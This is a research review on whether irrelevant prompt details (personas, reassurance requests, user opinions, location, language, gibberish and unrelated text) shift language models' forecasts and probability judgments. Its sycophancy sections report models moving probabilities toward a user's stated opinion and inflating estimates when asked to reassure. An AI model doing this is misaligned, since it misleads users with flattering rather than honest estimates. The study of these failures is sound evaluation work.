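Some earlier work suggested that personas do change forecasts. In *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, Hansen, Horton and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini forecast the period from 1999 to 2023 using personas based on real participants in that US survey. When they replaced the personas with a generic forecaster, average errors for real GDP rose by 4 to 15%. Iadisernia and Camassa say this partly contrasts with their own finding.

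The conflict is smaller than that suggests, because Hansen and colleagues found that errors without personas were close to the original ones for most variables and horizons, and the differences were usually not statistically significant. The information in the prompt mattered far more. When they also removed the current economic data and the previous survey's median forecasts, errors for real GDP rose by 53 to 757%.

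Something other than expertise could also explain the GDP result. The prompt that Hansen and colleagues presented at a conference in November 2025 gives each forecaster's name, university, employer and country of origin, and a real name might lead the model to recall that person's published views. Iadisernia and Camassa removed every persona that named an individual. Neither experiment tests whether names have this effect.

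Personas can also contain evidence. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) simulates the expectations of chief financial officers who answered a survey, and reports that forecasts improved as the prompt included more characteristics of each officer's firm. Those characteristics are relevant when the task is to predict what a particular officer expects.

Other personas contain advice on how to forecast. Osborn, Valecha and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs*, compared seven personas on forecasts of employment trends. For quarterly job postings in US sectors in 2024 and 2025, five of the seven had these squared errors:

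| Persona | Average across sectors | Median across sectors |
|---|---|---|
| Unified Researcher | 1,335 | 1,278 |
| HR Manager | 1,579 | 1,494 |
| Economics Researcher | 2,040 | 1,833 |
| Policy Researcher | 2,422 | 2,058 |
| AI Researcher | 2,797 | 1,216 |

Osborn and colleagues conclude that a model forecasts better in practical roles, such as HR manager, than in speculative ones. But in their prompts, they told the HR manager to "cap implausible year-over-year spikes" and the economics researcher to "dampen extremes and smooth trajectories". Such advice could change a forecast under any job title, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the role. The comparison also includes no prompt without a persona.

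The ranking is also fragile. The AI researcher had the worst average error of the seven personas but the best median error, so its last place was due to very poor forecasts for some sectors. No persona did as well as a simple average of the last three observations, which had an average squared error of 526.

### Forecasts meant to reassure

An audience cue is a description of who will read the answer or how the reader should feel about it. In a small informal experiment, GPT-4o was asked for the probability that researchers will solve AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, before 2040. The prompt described the audience as either a researcher or a policymaker, and either did or did not add that the model was trying to reassure them. Each of the four versions was used eight times, in separate conversations.

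The choice between researcher and policymaker made little difference. Asking for reassurance raised the estimate by nearly 30% (probably percentage points) for both. When the experimenter then repeated the question within one conversation, without any new information, the estimate drifted down if the prompt asked for reassurance and up if it did not.

An effect of that size would be alarming, but 32 conversations about one question are weak evidence for it. The write-up doesn't report how much the eight answers to each version varied, so nobody can calculate a noise floor. There was no version without an audience, and the question doesn't define what would count as solving alignment. A model asked to reassure someone might use a more generous definition, and the two numbers would then refer to different events. A better test would use many questions with clear conditions for a yes and include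 a request that changes the tone without favouring either outcome, such as "write for a busy reader".

### Bending towards the user's opinion

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree too readily with its user. It is hard to measure in forecasts because the user's opinion can be evidence. If people who expect a negotiation to fail are right more often than not, a forecaster should take their view into account.

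Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, added a control for this. They asked models for probabilities in three tasks: predicting how a partly finished conversation would end, judging whether an action was moral, and whether it was acceptable in a given country. One version of each question contained no opinion. Another said that a person with a common first name believed in the outcome, and a third replaced the name with "I". If a model treats the opinion only as evidence, the user's view should shift its probability about as much as the named person's.

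They measured shifts in *log odds*, the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, so an increase of 0.35 multiplies the odds by about 1.4. The last column below converts the extra effect of the user's opinion into percentages, for a forecast that starts at 50%.

| Model | Effect of a named person's opinion | Extra effect when the opinion is the user's | A 50% forecast becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.08 | +0.07 | 52% |
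| GPT-4o mini | +0.32 | +0.08 | 52% |
| Phi-4 | +0.18 | +0.20 | 55% |
| Mistral 7B | +0.26 | +0.35 | 59% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | +0.62 | 65% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | +1.16 | 76% |

The extra effect was statistically significant for every model. Without the control, GPT-4o mini would have looked far more sycophantic than it was, since most of its shift also occurred when the opinion belonged to someone else. The two small Llama models barely responded to the named person's opinion but moved a long way towards the user's. These results measure probability judgments directly, but they combine all three tasks, and only the conversation task involves a forecast.

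The control isn't perfect. A user may know more about the situation than a stranger with a common first name, which would justify giving the user's opinion some extra weight. Atwell and colleagues also point out that mentioning only one person's opinion may hint at what the user thinks, so the named-person version could also produce some sycophancy.

Evidence from benchmark answers makes it less plausible that models treat users' opinions as evidence. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with users' incorrect opinions 63.7% of the time on average. Describing the user as a beginner, intermediate or advanced student of the subject changed that rate by at most 4.4 percentage points for any model. Someone who treated the opinions as evidence would have trusted the advanced user more.

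Atwell and colleagues also tested whether the user's opinion made the models' probabilities less consistent with each other. They asked each model how likely an outcome was, and how likely a piece of evidence would be if the outcome did or did not occur. They then used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability the model should give after seeing the evidence, and compared it with the one it gave. Adding the user's opinion changed the typical error only slightly, with effects ranging from a 3-point decrease to a 6-point increase across models. In some cases the error fell because the model had responded too little to the evidence and the opinion happened to push its probability in the right direction.

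Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, traced part of the cause of sycophancy to a small number of *attention heads*, components that carry information from one token to another. These heads bring the stated opinion to the end of the prompt, where it biases the model's retrieval of an answer. Disabling them greatly reduced sycophancy and left factual accuracy largely intact. Asking "Are you sure?", which states no opinion, acted through different heads that suppressed the original correct answer. The study tested factual answers, so whether the same heads affect forecasts remains open. If they do, repeating a question could change a probability through different heads than stating an opinion does.

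### Which of these shifts are failures?

Whether a persona should change a forecast depends on whose estimate the prompt requests. Stevanović wanted to simulate economists with different memories, so identical forecasts would have been a failure. But if the operator of a commercial service added the same biography only to make the answers sound authoritative, a change in the forecasts would breach invariance. Advice such as "dampen extremes" is an instruction about method, and a model that follows it is doing what the developer asked.

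A request to reassure the reader concerns tone, so it should change the wording of a forecast but not the probability. Developers can enforce this by having the model state its probability before the prompt mentions the audience.

When a user states an opinion, a model can reasonably shift its forecast as much as it would if someone else had stated the same opinion. A larger shift is a breach unless the user has relevant knowledge. With a tolerance of 2 percentage points, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini would meet this standard on average, while the two small Llama models would fail by a wide margin.

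## Do locations, languages and personal details change probability estimates?

A user's city helps predict whether it will rain there tomorrow, but not who will win an election in another country. No published experiment appears to test whether models' forecasts reflect this difference by changing only the user's location. Models' answers often changed when researchers varied locations, languages and personal details in related tasks, such as judging images and estimating past death tolls, but few of those details were strictly irrelevant.

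### A location in the user's profile

*Location, Location, Generation* (2026) varies the city that ChatGPT's search tool receives as the user's location and records which websites ChatGPT cites. Of the 300 questions, a third are about finding something nearby ("best plumber near me"), a third depend on the place in other ways (sales tax on a car), and a third don't depend on it ("best robot vacuum"). ChatGPT answers each question twice for each city, which gives a measure of random variation to subtract from the differences between cities. To test forecasts, the experiment would only need to record probabilities instead of citations.

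Location data can affect a model's output even when the request has nothing to do with geography. In *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, Col and Chan (2026) added location data to neutral requests for creative writing and general answers. Llama 3.1 8B referred to places in 0.04% of its answers without the data and 31.7% with it. With the data, the rate was 21.3% for Qwen3-8B and 8.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

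A user in Osaka might enjoy a story set there, so references to the user's location aren't clearly mistakes. But when Col and Chan replaced the location with the word "Unknown", references to places still rose to as much as 72 times their normal rate, which is harder to defend. A test on forecasts should therefore compare one city with another, or with "Unknown". Comparing a profile with no profile would mix the effect of the city with the effect of having a profile.

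*Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026) has the closest test of this on numerical estimates. Models estimated how hard Brazilian exam questions are, and adding a one-token country cue caused small, systematic shifts that depended on the model and the school subject. However, the country could be relevant to the estimate, because difficulty depends on who takes the exam.

### Naming the place in an image

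The largest experiment on place names tested judgments of images rather than forecasts. In *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage*, Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 27 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, images taken before and after 43 disasters. They asked whether each image showed disaster-damaged buildings, and varied only the sentence before the question. None of these sentences mentioned a disaster.

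| Sentence before the question | Damage reported when all buildings were intact | Damage reported when some were damaged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 68.5% |
| Names the place shown | 12.6% | 72.7% |
| Names a place with no well-known disaster | 2.5% | 54.5% |

Place names can be relevant here, because buildings in a city that has just had an earthquake are more likely to be damaged. The name could therefore reasonably settle a doubtful case. A result from Chen and colleagues supports this reading. When they added dates up to two years before or after the disaster, the models that had learned the order of events reported no extra damage for the earlier dates.

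However, if a model uses the name reasonably, the name should affect its estimate less as the image becomes clearer. Suppose the name doubles the odds of damage. If the probability of damage based on an unclear image is 30%, the name should raise it to 46%. If the probability based on a clear image is 1%, the name should raise it only to 2%. Chen and colleagues found the opposite. On images of intact areas taken after a disaster, naming the place raised false reports of damage by 5.6 points. When the models could also see the same area before the disaster, which makes any change easier to spot, the increase was 16.9 points.

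Two further checks combined the place name with the date of the disaster. In the first, models reported damage in 9.2% of answers about a plain grey image when given the name and date, compared with 0.8% without them. In the second, Chen and colleagues also gave the models the true share of damaged buildings. When that share is zero, the name and date add no information about the damage, so they are irrelevant by the probabilistic definition. They still raised false reports by 6.6 points, compared with 14.5 points when the models weren't given the true share.

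The bias also affected simulated decisions. Models had one rescue team to send to either a damaged site or an intact one. They chose the intact site 10.6 percentage points more often when it had the name of the disaster's location and the damaged site had the name of a control place than when the names were swapped.

When a prompt leaves out the location, a model may guess it, and the guess may affect its answer. Chen and colleagues used 204 images of residential areas in 34 countries, none with visible damage. For images from countries without recent major conflict, open-weight models reported damage 19.3% of the time when they guessed a conflict-affected country and 6.9% when they guessed another country. The guess may not have caused the difference, since something that looks like rubble could prompt both the guess and the report. But naming a country in the prompt had a similar effect.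 Across all the images, reports of damage fell from 12.8% to 3.3% when the prompt named a country without recent major conflict, and rose to 15.0% when it named a different conflict-affected country.

### The language of the question

The number of people killed in an airstrike does not depend on the language of the question about it. In *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025) randomly selected 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurds from a research database. For each strike, they gave GPT-3.5 the date and place and asked how many people had been killed, 50 times in the attacker's language and 50 times in the language of the group attacked. The model translated the questions and answers, and native speakers checked a sample.

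GPT-3.5's death estimates were 34% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic (±11 points) and 33% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish (±12 points). When asked in the attacker's language, it was also more likely to deny that a strike had happened or to describe a different event. Counting those answers as zero deaths would widen the average gap to more than 50%. GPT-4 showed the same tendency in a smaller check of ten strikes from each conflict.

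A gap between languages shows that at least one answer is wrong, but a tester needs outside evidence to know which. For the Israeli strikes, GPT-3.5's figures in both languages were higher than those in Arabic news reports, which matched the database, so the model's lower estimates were more accurate. Steinert and Kazenwadel suggest that the figures were too high because the model confused little-known strikes with deadlier, more famous ones, or gave running totals for several attacks.

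Their explanation implies that language affects which memories a model retrieves, and Chen and colleagues' results fit this. Naming a place and date raised false reports of damage by 10.6 points in languages with large Wikipedia editions and by 2.1 points in languages with small ones.

The closest evidence on forecasts comes from *When LLMs Go Abroad* (Cao, Wang and Yi, 2026). The researchers had ChatGPT 4.1 and DeepSeek R1, whose training data ended in mid-2024, forecast the share prices and earnings of nearly 5,000 Chinese firms at the end of that year. ChatGPT's price forecasts were on average 2.4 yuan higher than DeepSeek's, or 12.5% of the average price, and were less accurate. The gap remained when the researchers changed the language of the prompt.

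Both models' forecasts could still have differed between the two languages. If a Chinese prompt lowered both forecasts by one yuan, the gap between them would not change. The gap probably arose because the models had different information about the firms. It disappeared when the prompt included summaries of Chinese news about each firm, and the models did not differ on invented firms with Chinese-sounding names. ChatGPT was also relatively pessimistic about firms whose good news had appeared mainly in Chinese sources.

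Some newer models are fairly consistent across languages when they answer yes or no. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) asked models how they would vote on Swiss ballot proposals in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the proposals and Claude on 93.8%, compared with 58.3% for Llama and 50.0% for Mistral. These answers are opinions, not probability estimates, and a model could answer yes in two languages even if its probability of yes was 90% in one and 60% in the other.

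Translation can change a question's meaning, so a test of whether language affects a model's judgments needs human raters as a control. *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (2026) includes human raters, who mostly agreed on how urgent a message was regardless of the language they read it in. Llama 3.2, however, rated the urgency of the same gas leak differently depending on the language.

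Language can also be evidence about the user. In *Cash or Comfort?* (2025), models decided how much money would make up for an inconvenience. Prompts in languages other than English usually raised the amount, sometimes up to a hundredfold. Differences in the cost of living could justify some change, but the pattern across languages did not clearly support that explanation.

### Adding trivial facts about a patient

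Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026), in *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, came closer to testing a forecast. They asked four models to score the risk that psychiatric patients would need hospital care. The 50 patients were invented, so there were no outcomes to check the scores against. Each patient's profile began with 15 clinically relevant features, such as age, diagnosis and hours of sleep. They then added supposedly insignificant facts, such as eye color or a favorite season, in random batches of five until each profile had 50 of these facts. They used four styles of prompt and collected five answers from each model to every version, 44,000 in all.

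Panda and colleagues measured instability as the absolute difference between a patient's average score with the added facts and the average without them. In every model, the first five facts produced the largest increase in instability. They conclude that models are more sensitive to whether irrelevant information is present than to how much of it there is.

Sampling noise could produce the same pattern. Before any facts are added, instability is zero because the baseline average is compared with itself. After that, it is the difference between two averages of five answers each, and noise alone would make those averages differ, on average, by about half the standard deviation of a single answer. Measured instability would therefore jump from zero to that level at the first batch and then level off, even if the added facts had no effect on the answers. Panda and colleagues did not subtract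 this noise. A second set of five answers to the original profiles would show how much of the jump is noise.

A constant level of noise can't explain why instability keeps rising as more facts are added to a profile, so the rise is better evidence of a real effect. At the strict threshold that Panda and colleagues set to allow for multiple tests, instability rose detectably in 8 of the 16 combinations of model and prompt style: all four for GPT-4o mini, three for Llama 3.3 70B, one for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Part of the rise could still be noise if longer profiles made the answers more variable.

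Some of the facts may also have been relevant, because Panda and colleagues chose them by their own judgment. Eye color is a safe choice, but exercise, relationship status, skipping breakfast and binge-watching television might each be related to a person's mental health. Even so, some of the models' explanations were hard to defend. In one, having a driver's license added 0.5 to a patient's risk because it was a "potential barrier to accessing care". A cleaner test would use only facts that psychiatrists had independently rated as irrelevant, much as Tetlock and Boettger pretested theirs.

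Demographic labels raise the same issue, since a patient's age or sex is relevant to some diagnoses but not others. A 2025 study by Omar and colleagues found that such details influenced models' medical decisions in ways that clinical guidelines do not support. Testers can use the guidelines as an outside standard for which details are relevant, but they have no such standard for the list of trivial facts.

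### Details that do predict something

A change in the answer proves nothing by itself if the detail is informative. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked models for the probability that a traveler would choose each of 300 US airports as a destination. They measured how far the probabilities moved by *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which compares each of two distributions with their average and is zero if they are identical. These are the average shifts for Llama models:

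| Change to the prompt | Shift |
|---|---|
| Add a description of the traveler | 0.13 |
| Change the traveler's age | 0.33 |
| Change the traveler's education | 0.26 |
| Depart from a regional airport instead of a hub | 0.31 |
| Travel in summer instead of winter | 0.10 |

Students and retirees plausibly fly to different places, so the large shift for age may be correct. The season surely matters too, yet it had the smallest effect, so the model may respond too little to it. Treating every shift as a failure would count that small effect in the model's favor. Huang and colleagues had no data on real travelers, so nobody can tell which shifts are too large or too small. The answers were also noisy. Two successive answers to an unchanged prompt differed by an average of 0.08 to 0.19, depending on the stage of sampling, about as much as the shifts for the description and the season.

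A user's own identity is usually weaker evidence than the identity of the person whose choice the model has to predict. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) put 573 questions to 12 models, with variations that included "I am a Democrat" and "I am Hispanic". Every model showed some sensitivity to these statements. One voter's party is almost no evidence of who will win a national election, but it could be a reason to explain the candidates' policies differently. The overall result covers both forecasts and questions about policy, so it does not show how much the statements changed the forecasts.

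Many of the models refused to predict the winner, so Cen and colleagues inferred their predictions from other answers. They asked what share of all voters, and of each candidate's voters, would give a certain answer in an exit poll. In a simplified version with two candidates, suppose a model expects the answer from a share $h$ of Harris voters, $t$ of Trump voters and $a$ of all voters. Harris's implied share of the vote is then

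$$w = \frac{a-t}{h-t}.$$

The implied winner changed with the exit poll question, which is direct evidence of inconsistent forecasts. However, the method exaggerates small errors when the two groups answer alike. If $h$ is 52% and $t$ is 47%, Harris gets 60% of the vote when $a$ is 50%, but 40% when $a$ is 49%. Repeating the calculation with and without "I am a Democrat", on questions that divide the two groups more sharply, could show whether the user's party changes the forecast. Cen and colleagues have published the answers needed to try this.

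### A pronoun for somebody else

The most clearly irrelevant detail is a single word about another person. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models to choose "he" or "she" for the blank in sentences such as "The mechanic called to inform the customer that BLANK had completed the repair." They then added a sentence before it in which the mechanic tells the customer that "her car" or "his car" will be ready in the morning. The added pronoun refers to the customer, while the blank refers to the mechanic.

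Kumar and colleagues repeated this with 360 sentences and estimated each model's probability of choosing the feminine pronoun from the share of runs in which it did so. All five models tended to repeat the gender of the first pronoun, more strongly when it was feminine. In most of them, the first pronoun's gender predicted the choice better than any other feature tested, including stereotypes about the job or role. An unrelated sentence without pronouns had less effect in every model except Llama 3.1 8B. The "her" and "his" versions differ by one word, so the presence of extra text can't explain the difference in their results.

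The pronoun is considered irrelevant because, according to linguistic theory, it gives no information about a different person's gender. Kumar and colleagues did not test whether people actually ignore it. Their experiment measures the probability of a word in an invented sentence, not of a future event.

If the models repeated the first pronoun a fixed share of the time, one correction could remove the effect. Kumar and colleagues tested this with *Contextuality-by-Default*, a method that checks whether the answers could be explained by a probability that exists before the first pronoun appears plus a direct shift caused by that pronoun. This explanation failed for 19% of the 180 sentence pairs with Qwen 2.5 7B and 52% with Phi-4. The failure rate also depended on the order of the answer options. For OpenAI's GPT OSS 20B, it was more than a quarter when the masculine pronoun was listed first,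 but only 3% when the feminine one was.

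## Does unrelated text before the question change answers?

Unrelated text before a question can change a model's answer, even if the text is gibberish. The clearest evidence comes from benchmark questions, where the effect usually doesn't show in total scores because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. Experiments with meaningful text have mostly measured political opinions, which sometimes shifted in a consistent direction. None of these experiments measured forecasts.

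### Ten thousand tokens of gibberish

Zhang and colleagues built a vocabulary of 10,000 strings of random letters, such as "grfogdm", leaving out any that are common in English. They used these strings to make ten passages of about 10,000 tokens each. Eight models then answered up to 500 questions from each of four tests, with reasoning switched off or set to its lowest level. Each model answered each question 20 times with a passage and 20 times without.

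The table compares GPT-5.5, one of the most stable models, with Mistral Large 3, one of the least stable. INS is the average change per question in either direction. WTD is the average fall on the worst-affected tenth of questions. Both are in percentage points, after subtracting the noise floor.

| Test | Model | Accuracy without gibberish | Change in accuracy | INS | WTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
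| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice, many subjects) | GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| | Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | GPT-5.5 | 63.8% | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| | Mistral Large 3 | 50.7% | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) | GPT-5.5 | 12.9% | 0.0 | 1.4 | 4.3 |
| | Mistral Large 3 | 5.1% | 0.0 | 2.7 | 12.2 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | GPT-5.5 | 50.0% | −0.9 | 2.4 | 11.0 |
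| | Mistral Large 3 | 28.7% | −1.8 | 9.6 | 51.6 |

The low figures for Humanity's Last Exam are weak evidence of stability, because the models had few correct answers to lose.

Average accuracy changed by at most 2.3 points in 28 of the 32 combinations of model and test. In the two large exceptions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy on GPQA rose by 8.5 points when gibberish came first, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy on SimpleQA fell by 5.9 points.

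Results on most questions hardly changed, but a few changed a lot. On MMLU-Pro, the 10% of questions that improved most and the 10% that worsened most together accounted for 88% of the total change. If the changes had followed a bell curve, those two groups would have accounted for about 44%.

GPT-5.4, for example, correctly named Liverpool as the runner-up in a Champions League group, but named Napoli when the question followed the gibberish. Another question asked which of several vowels lacks a vertical axis of symmetry. GPT-5.4 chose Z, which isn't a vowel, without the gibberish, but correctly chose E with it. Zhang and colleagues had a model classify the new errors on the questions that lost the most accuracy. The model classified 62% of the MMLU-Pro errors as calculation mistakes and 96% of the SimpleQA errors as wrong facts.

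### Which questions change

The affected questions differ from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00, so knowing that gibberish harmed one model's answer to a question did not help predict its effect on another's. Sampling noise does not explain this result. When Zhang and colleagues split each model's answers into halves, the changes in the two halves had an average correlation of 0.73. They calculate that a true correlation of 0.30 between models would still have appeared as at least 0.22.

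So no single list of fragile questions can cover all models. A new version of a model may also need its own test. In a separate experiment with smaller models, the changes in Gemma 4 12B's answers before its final training had a correlation of only 0.01 with the changes after it.

A model's uncertainty about a question partly predicts how much gibberish before the question will change its accuracy, but not whether accuracy will rise or fall. Zhang and colleagues measured GPT-5.4's uncertainty by how evenly its answers without gibberish split between right and wrong. When they used separate answers to measure uncertainty and the size of the change (on a log-odds scale), the correlation was 0.21. Noise would have limited even a perfect relationship to about 0.43, so the true link is probably stronger than 0.21 suggests. Their initial correlation of 0.66 was inflated because the same answers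 went into both measures, so chance variation in those answers affected both.

Uncertain questions still changed more when Zhang and colleagues measured changes in log odds, with a correlation of 0.21. This measure accounts for the greater room that probabilities near 50% have to move. Adding 0.4 to the log odds, for example, raises a probability of 50% to 60%, but a probability of 95% only to 97%. The extra room alone therefore does not explain why uncertain questions change more. Ambiguous wording does not explain it either, because questions that other models flagged as ambiguous changed no more than the rest.

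Even ten tokens of gibberish, or three or four made-up words, noticeably affected both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. A sentence giving the date is about that long, so the scatter that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found across dates may have the same cause. GPT-5.4's losses on the worst-affected questions kept growing up to 10,000 tokens, while GPT-5.5's levelled off after 100.

Passages of different lengths also affected different questions. For GPT-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens correlated at 0.59 with those caused by 100 tokens, but at only 0.08 with those caused by 10,000 tokens. Testing with a short passage therefore reveals little about which questions a long conversation will affect.

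Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 with more natural text, using random web pages and a conversation in which the model had already answered 20 other questions from the same test. The earlier questions and answers produced the highest INS of any text they tried, on both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA. Of their tests, this one is also the closest to ordinary use, since people often ask a model several questions in a row.

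### From correct answers to probabilities

These experiments measured the chance of a correct answer. How closely that chance corresponds to a forecast depends on how a researcher obtains the forecast. The two correspond exactly if the forecast is the share of yeses among repeated answers. Suppose a model answered yes in 14 of 20 tries without extra text and in 10 of 20 with it, and the event then happened. Both its chance of being right and its forecast fell from 70% to 50%.

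A model's answer is less closely linked to its probability if the model writes the probability as a number. It could switch between yes and no from one try to the next and still write 50% every time. Its probability could also change without changing its answer, as with the votes on Swiss ballot proposals, and a test of correctness would miss this.

There are still reasons to expect gibberish to change some written forecasts. Forecasting questions are uncertain, and gibberish changed answers to uncertain questions more. Forecasts also depend on remembered facts and arithmetic, and gibberish caused errors in both. But we can't estimate from these experiments how many forecasts would change or by how much. An INS of 2.4 points on MMLU-Pro does not mean that forecasts would move by an average of 2.4 points.

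### Later training can make models less stable

After a model learns to predict huge amounts of text in *pretraining*, developers use *post-training* to teach it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Zhang and colleagues found that post-training made two open-weight models worse at ignoring gibberish. They used the original MMLU test with 1,000 tokens of gibberish, and read the probability of the correct option directly from the token probabilities, which avoids sampling noise.

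| Model | Accuracy | INS | WTD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B before post-training | 72.5% | 3.7 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B after post-training | 73.8% | 6.3 | 21.3 |
| Gemma 4 12B before post-training | 58.5% | 6.7 | 24.5 |
| Gemma 4 12B after post-training | 78.5% | 8.4 | 40.7 |

Part of Gemma's higher WTD may reflect its higher accuracy, since it had more correct answers to lose. Qwen's accuracy hardly changed, so the rise in its WTD is harder to explain this way.

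Zhang and colleagues then tracked instability through the training of OLMo-3 7B, whose developers released copies from every stage. The instability appeared gradually during pretraining, as accuracy improved. Later training on example answers raised instability substantially but had only a modest effect on accuracy, and training on people's preferences between answers raised instability again. The training data also seemed to matter. When training started from the same copy, question-and-answer text raised INS from 5.0 to 6.5, while mathematics and code raised it only to 5.2. Both brought accuracy from 25% to a little under 45%.

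A higher INS after post-training doesn't necessarily mean that the model changes its mind more often. Suppose gibberish lowers a model's probability for the correct option from 60% to 40%. If post-training made all its probabilities more extreme, the same gibberish might lower the probability from 90% to 10%. The model's preferred option switches in both cases, but the measured change is four times as large in the second. Counting how often the preferred option switches would show whether this explains the rise. Either way, the larger swing is a problem for anyone who reads forecasts from token probabilities.

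### Arguments and political books

Unlike gibberish, a book or a debate has meaning that could push answers in a particular direction. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their opinions, gave them a task that filled the conversation with text, and then asked again. In two of the tasks, another model argued against them in a debate or tried to persuade them over ten rounds. The questions for these tasks were about moral dilemmas and whether to comply with requests that might be unsafe. In the other two, the models read political texts of up to 80,000 words or researched them on the web, and the questions were about 51 political issues, such as gun control.

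The table gives the share of opinions that changed.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Web research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% | 10.8% |

Deliberate persuasion changed more opinions than reading did, but the two tests used different questions, so the difference can't be attributed to persuasion alone. Some of the changes may also be sampling noise. Noise alone should change about as many opinions after web research as after reading, and only 1.7% of GPT-5's opinions changed after research, so noise is unlikely to explain the effect of reading on GPT-5. DeepSeek and GPT-OSS changed their opinions almost as often after research as after reading,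 so their figures could be mostly noise.

All of this text was relevant to the questions. A good argument is a reason to change one's mind, and a conservative book may well contain arguments about gun control. Reading generally moved the models' opinions towards the politics of the text, as one would expect if they were responding to its content.

Geng and colleagues tried to separate a book's general outlook from what it says about the issue in question. They used a measure of similarity in meaning to find the sentences closest to each issue, and replaced them with a marker. In this smaller test of six texts and ten issues, Grok 4 changed its opinions far more often than in the main experiment. After conservative texts, it changed 87% of them with the 10 closest sentences hidden and 90% with the 200 closest hidden. Geng and colleagues conclude that the overall framing of a text matters more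 than specific information about the issue. But a long conservative book is still conservative without those sentences, so the result doesn't show how a text on an unrelated subject would affect answers.

### A paragraph about a table

D'Avenia and Basile (2025), in *Quantifying the Influence of Irrelevant Contexts on Political Opinions Produced by LLMs*, used text that was much closer to being unrelated. They put the first paragraph of a Wikipedia article before each of the 62 statements in the Political Compass Test, which scores people from −10 to 10 on an economic scale, where higher means more right-wing, and a social scale, where higher means more authoritarian. Six of the articles were about everyday objects, six about kinds of music and six about US presidents. For each article, D'Avenia and Basile calculated 40 scores from 40 versions of the prompt and compared them with the scores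 for the same prompts without the article.

Their main results come from a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its tendency to refuse questions removed. The ordinary version took no clear position in about 35% of its answers, which made its scores hard to compare. These are some of the average shifts:

| Article | Economic scale | Social scale |
|---|---|---|
| Table | +1.19 | +0.33 |
| Bottle | +1.07 | +0.35 |
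| Sink | +0.68 | +0.97 |
| Jazz | +0.07 | −0.17 |
| Gospel music | +0.58 | +1.46 |
| Barack Obama | −1.58 | −0.57 |
| Donald Trump | +5.25 | +3.01 |

All six objects moved the model's score to the right on the economic scale, and four of the shifts were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. A one-point shift is about as large as the gap between Trump's and Hillary Clinton's 2016 scores on the same scale of the questionnaire. The model sometimes mentioned the object in its answer, comparing a sink's purpose to that of an economic system, and in one case it wrote as if it were a sink.

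The paragraphs about objects also serve as a placebo. They moved the economic score an average of 0.9 points to the right, perhaps partly because any paragraph of encyclopedia text has some effect. Obama's paragraph moved the score 1.6 points to the left compared with no text, and about 2.5 points compared with the objects. The jazz paragraph seems to have had no effect compared with no text, but a mild leftward effect compared with the paragraph about a table.

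This finding may not generalize. Objects had little effect on Mistral 7B, the other model that D'Avenia and Basile tested, and both models are small. D'Avenia and Basile also used only one paragraph for each object, so the wording could be responsible for the effect. And political opinions, unlike forecasts, can't be scored for accuracy. Still, the result suggests that unrelated text can push many answers in the same direction. Averaging over questions mostly canceled the effect of gibberish, but it would not cancel a shift like that.

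### Words already seen become more likely

One known cause of such effects is *contextual entrainment*, in which a model assigns a higher probability to any token that has already appeared in the prompt, relevant or not. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) named and measured it in *Llama See, Llama Do*. Putting "Japan is in Asia", or just the word "Asia", before "Greece is located on the continent of" makes the model more likely to complete the sentence with "Asia". Even a random word such as "Promotion", placed before a question about the colour of mangoes, becomes more likely as the answer.

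The effect is easiest to describe with *logits*, the scores that a model computes for every token before turning them into probabilities. If token $a$ has the logit $\ell_a$ and token $b$ has $\ell_b$, then

$$\frac{P(a)}{P(b)} = e^{\ell_a - \ell_b}.$$

Adding 1 to the logit of $a$ therefore multiplies its odds against $b$ by about 2.7, whatever they were before. Niu and colleagues found that appearing in the prompt can make a token 10 to 100 times more probable. Most of these tokens start with a probability between 0.001% and 0.1%, so they usually remain unlikely. In a test on capital cities with Llama 3.1 8B, the misleading city rose on average from about the 1,757th most likely token to the 38th. The correct city stayed first, so a benchmark would show no change even though the probabilities had changed.

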